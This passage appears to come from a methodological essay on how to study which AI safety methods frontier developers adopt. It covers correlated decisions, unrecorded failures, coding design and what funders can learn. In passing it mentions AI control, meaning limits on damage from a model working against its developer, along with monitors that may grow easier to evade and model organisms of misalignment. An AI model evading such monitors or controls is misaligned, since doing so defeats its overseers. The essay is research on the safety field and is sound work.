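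Developers may also adopt a safeguard because a model is more dangerous, just as hospitals give the most treatment to the patients who are most likely to die. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections for Astra because it classes Astra as its first model with critical cyber capabilities. A table that used adoption as a stand-in for safety would count monitoring as most successful when it was most widely used, even if the monitor had become easier to evade. The outcome column should therefore be headed "used by a developer", and readers should not treat a path to adoption as a path to safety.

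### One decision, several cases

A few companies make most of the decisions about adoption. Delaney and colleagues studied only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which they described as arguably the leading developers. If the adoption of twelve methods depends on the judgement of three companies, the outcomes may reflect far fewer than twelve separate decisions.

In the invented table, all four programmes on the path `L*C` succeeded. The chance of that happening by luck was 3 per cent if their outcomes were independent. The table below gives the chance if two developers each made one decision covering two of the four methods, and if one developer decided on all four together. It still assumes six successes among the twelve programmes.

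| How the four programmes on `L*C` got their outcomes | Chance that all four succeed by luck |
|---|---|
| Four separate decisions | 3% |
| Two decisions, each covering two programmes | 14% |
| One decision covering all four | 50% |

If there was only a single decision, the four programmes provide as much evidence as one coin toss. The truth table, consistency and coverage are the same in all three situations.

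Companies also watch each other. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. If developers agreed on such a standard, several might adopt the same monitoring method within weeks, and a researcher who counted each developer separately would count one agreement as several successes.

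Counting each method once is safer than pairing methods with developers to get more cases. Four methods and three developers would make twelve pairs, but a method's public metric and running costs would be much the same at all three companies, so the extra cases would add little to the comparison. The researcher should also record which developer adopted each method first and whether the others followed. Any permutation test should then reshuffle whole groups of methods that shared a decision, though with three developers there may be too few groups to detect an effect.

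### Failures that leave no record

Abandoned methods leave few records. Delaney and colleagues could not include unpublished company research. Arb also used only public information and acknowledges that it mostly captured work that researchers could already write up as papers. A project that a company stopped after three disappointing months may appear in neither source.

The drop-one-case test showed that losing one failure can change the result in the invented example. Failures are unlikely to go missing at random, though, so it would also be useful to test the loss of a whole group.

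| Failures missing from the table | Parsimonious solution |
|---|---|
| None | `L*C + M*D` |
| Those inside a developer (7 and 12) | `L + M*D` |
| Those outside a developer (8 to 11) | `C + D` or `C + ~L` |
| All six | every programme succeeds |

If developers don't report their own failures, having an inside team seems to be enough on its own for adoption. If outside teams run out of money and close without publishing a paper, one of the two tied solutions implies that being outside a developer guarantees adoption. Each of these solutions has perfect consistency and coverage for the programmes that remain in the data.

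Arb tries to keep track of work that didn't succeed by listing inactive agendas in a "Graveyard", whose entries include half of FAIR, a research laboratory at Meta. But a researcher can't learn from an entry whether any developer tried the method or why the work stopped.

An agenda's absence from a list is even weaker evidence of its status. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* initially left out "Social-instinct AGI", although the researcher behind it had been on the first year's list and was still working on it. The reviewers added it back after he commented. The 2025 edition lists what looks like the same work under the name "Brainlike-AGI Safety". Someone comparing the lists by name alone could have recorded the agenda as ended in both 2024 and 2025.

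The best remedy is to start with an old list and trace what happened to every method on it. Arb's first review dates from 2023, and Delaney and colleagues listed 80 company papers from January 2022 to July 2024. A researcher who took her methods from one of these lists would include those that later faded, because the list was made before most of the outcomes were known. Old lists miss methods that had already failed or that nobody had made public. A funder could fill some of that gap with its own files on finished grants, as CDKN did.

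### How quickly the entries go out of date

Delaney and colleagues sorted their 80 papers into nine approaches and had two more categories with no papers. One of these was the control of untrusted AIs, meaning techniques that limit the damage a model can do even if it is working against its developer. For the year to November 2025, Arb lists 22 outputs on control. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Delaney and colleagues covered only three companies and Arb counted work by anyone. Still, a researcher who described control in mid-2024 as an idea with little published work would soon have had to change that description.

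The categories also change. Arb explains in its *Methodology* that its classification is specific to one year and that its team split and merged many agendas while working on it. Arb estimates that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from July 2026, is more recent but covers areas of research, such as the assessment of loss-of-control risk. Researchers could use it to choose what to study, but its priorities have no teams or outcomes to score.

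Dating every entry would prevent much of the confusion. The researcher could score the conditions at the time a method first appeared in public, and the outcome three years later. The table wouldn't go out of date, because its claims would be about a fixed period. It wouldn't show whether the same combinations lead to adoption in the next period, and models are changing so quickly that a funder should expect some combinations to stop working.

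### A study that someone could carry out

A feasible study would take twelve to sixteen methods from an old list and use three conditions. Two of these could come from Delaney and colleagues, who identified three incentives for a company to pursue safety research, namely its reputation, regulation, and whether the research makes its products more useful. Reputation is hard to score for a single method, but regulation and usefulness are easier. The third condition would be the location of the original team. The researcher would write down definitions of all three conditions before anyone looked up an outcome.

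| Column | Scored 1 if | When |
|---|---|---|
| Inside team | the first author of the first public description worked at a frontier developer | first publication |
| Useful to the product | a published test found that the method also made the model more helpful or cheaper to run | within a year of first publication |
| Outside demand | a law, regulator or large customer had asked for the method or for what it does | before the developer's decision |
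| Used by a developer | a developer states that it used the method to train or run a released model | within three years of first publication |

The dates help to keep the conditions separate from the outcome, which CDKN's definitions of engagement and influence failed to do. They matter most for outside demand. Regulators often learn what is possible from what companies already do, so demand may follow adoption, in which case it can't have caused the adoption. For methods that no developer used, the researcher needs a substitute date, such as the end of the three years. That date gives demand more time to appear for unadopted methods than for adopted ones, so she should check whether a shorter period changes any scores.

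A researcher could reasonably add a public metric as a fourth condition, but only if two methods with the same scores on the first three conditions had different outcomes and the case evidence suggested that a metric explained the difference. The researcher should then also publish the three-condition table.

Two coders would score every entry separately, from the same file of documents. Those who score the conditions shouldn't know the outcomes. This is hard to arrange with specialists because they all know, for example, that developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers). Coders from outside the field would be better if the definitions are clear enough for them.

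A single percentage for agreement would be misleading with so few cases. If two coders each chose ten of the twelve methods at random to score 1 and scored the other two 0, they would agree on 72 per cent of the methods on average. Scoring twelve methods on three conditions and an outcome produces only 48 entries per coder, so the researcher can print both sets of scores in full. If the coders couldn't settle five entries, there would be 32 possible tables, and software could analyse them all in seconds.

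Someone also has to open every document. Arb used language models for simple sorting tasks and watched the results closely, but reported that its automated searches had systematically missed things. After publication, a commenter who described the work as "ours" reported that three titles under one agenda were invented, though their links were correct, and that a listed criticism didn't exist. Delaney and colleagues corrected their paper after a fault in their code excluded relevant work. A wrong title may do no harm in a list of 800 links, but in a table of twelve methods, an invented criticism or a missing paper could change a score and therefore the formula.

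The researcher would then publish the table and run the checks already described, namely the permutation test, the deletion of one case at a time and the threshold sweep. None of this would take very much work. If two coders each spent twenty hours on each of twelve methods, the coding would take 480 hours, about three months' work for one person. Each coder would spend ten times as long on a method as Arb spent on each agenda.

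### Checking whether a path operated

The formula would be a list of things to investigate. Suppose one path was "useful to the product and developed in-house", and it included reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers first developed this method for safety, according to Delaney and colleagues, and it also made models more helpful to users. Both conditions were present, but the table can't show whether a developer adopted the method because it was useful, because it improved safety, or because its inventors worked at the same company.

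For each path, the researcher would choose at least one method and look for dated evidence of how developers decided to use it. Emails, meeting notes and early drafts are better than recollections. If a developer had already decided to use a method before any customer asked for it, outside demand played no part in that decision, however the method was scored. She should also study a method that had most of the path's conditions but that no developer adopted. If the people who turned it down give a reason unrelated to the missing condition, that counts against the path.

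Much of this would need interviews. McLean did his because many ideas in the field were "not written down anywhere" and circulated only in conversation. But none of the members he approached at MIRI, a historically influential safety organisation that many of his interviewees criticised, was available. He usually wrote up an interview one to four months later, and he warns that opinions may have changed by then. Developers may be even less willing to discuss a method they rejected, and confidentiality agreements could prevent former staff from helping.

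### What a funder could learn

A funder would learn which routes to adoption have occurred. If three methods from outside teams had reached released models, and all three had met a demand from regulators, the funder would know that outsiders can get their methods used and would have three cases to study. It might also learn that several outside methods with no such demand had not been adopted. A programme manager could use both findings when deciding whom to talk to next.

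The table would not show the effect of an extra grant. Arb doesn't compile funding figures, and its list of funders for sparse coding begins "everyone, roughly". If every agenda has funding, funding can't explain why some succeeded. The staff estimates wouldn't help much either, because Arb gives a range of 10 to 50 full-time staff for several agendas, and a threshold of 30 would leave those agendas unscored.

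Better records of past grants would not be enough for the funder to learn what its money achieved, because it presumably supported the proposals that looked most promising. It would also need to compare projects it funded with similar ones it narrowly turned down, or choose at random between proposals it rated equally. Even then, a dozen projects would give only a rough answer.

Grants might do the least good where adoption is most reliable, because developers have their own reasons to pursue a method that improves their products and satisfies a regulator, and may well pay for the work themselves. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore this could waste money duplicating company research. They saw little published work, and little reason for companies to do more, in multi-agent safety, safety by design, and model organisms of misalignment, which are models deliberately created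 to behave badly. Methods from those areas would probably be listed as failures in a table about adoption, so a funder that backed only the successful combinations would pass over the work least likely to happen without its help.
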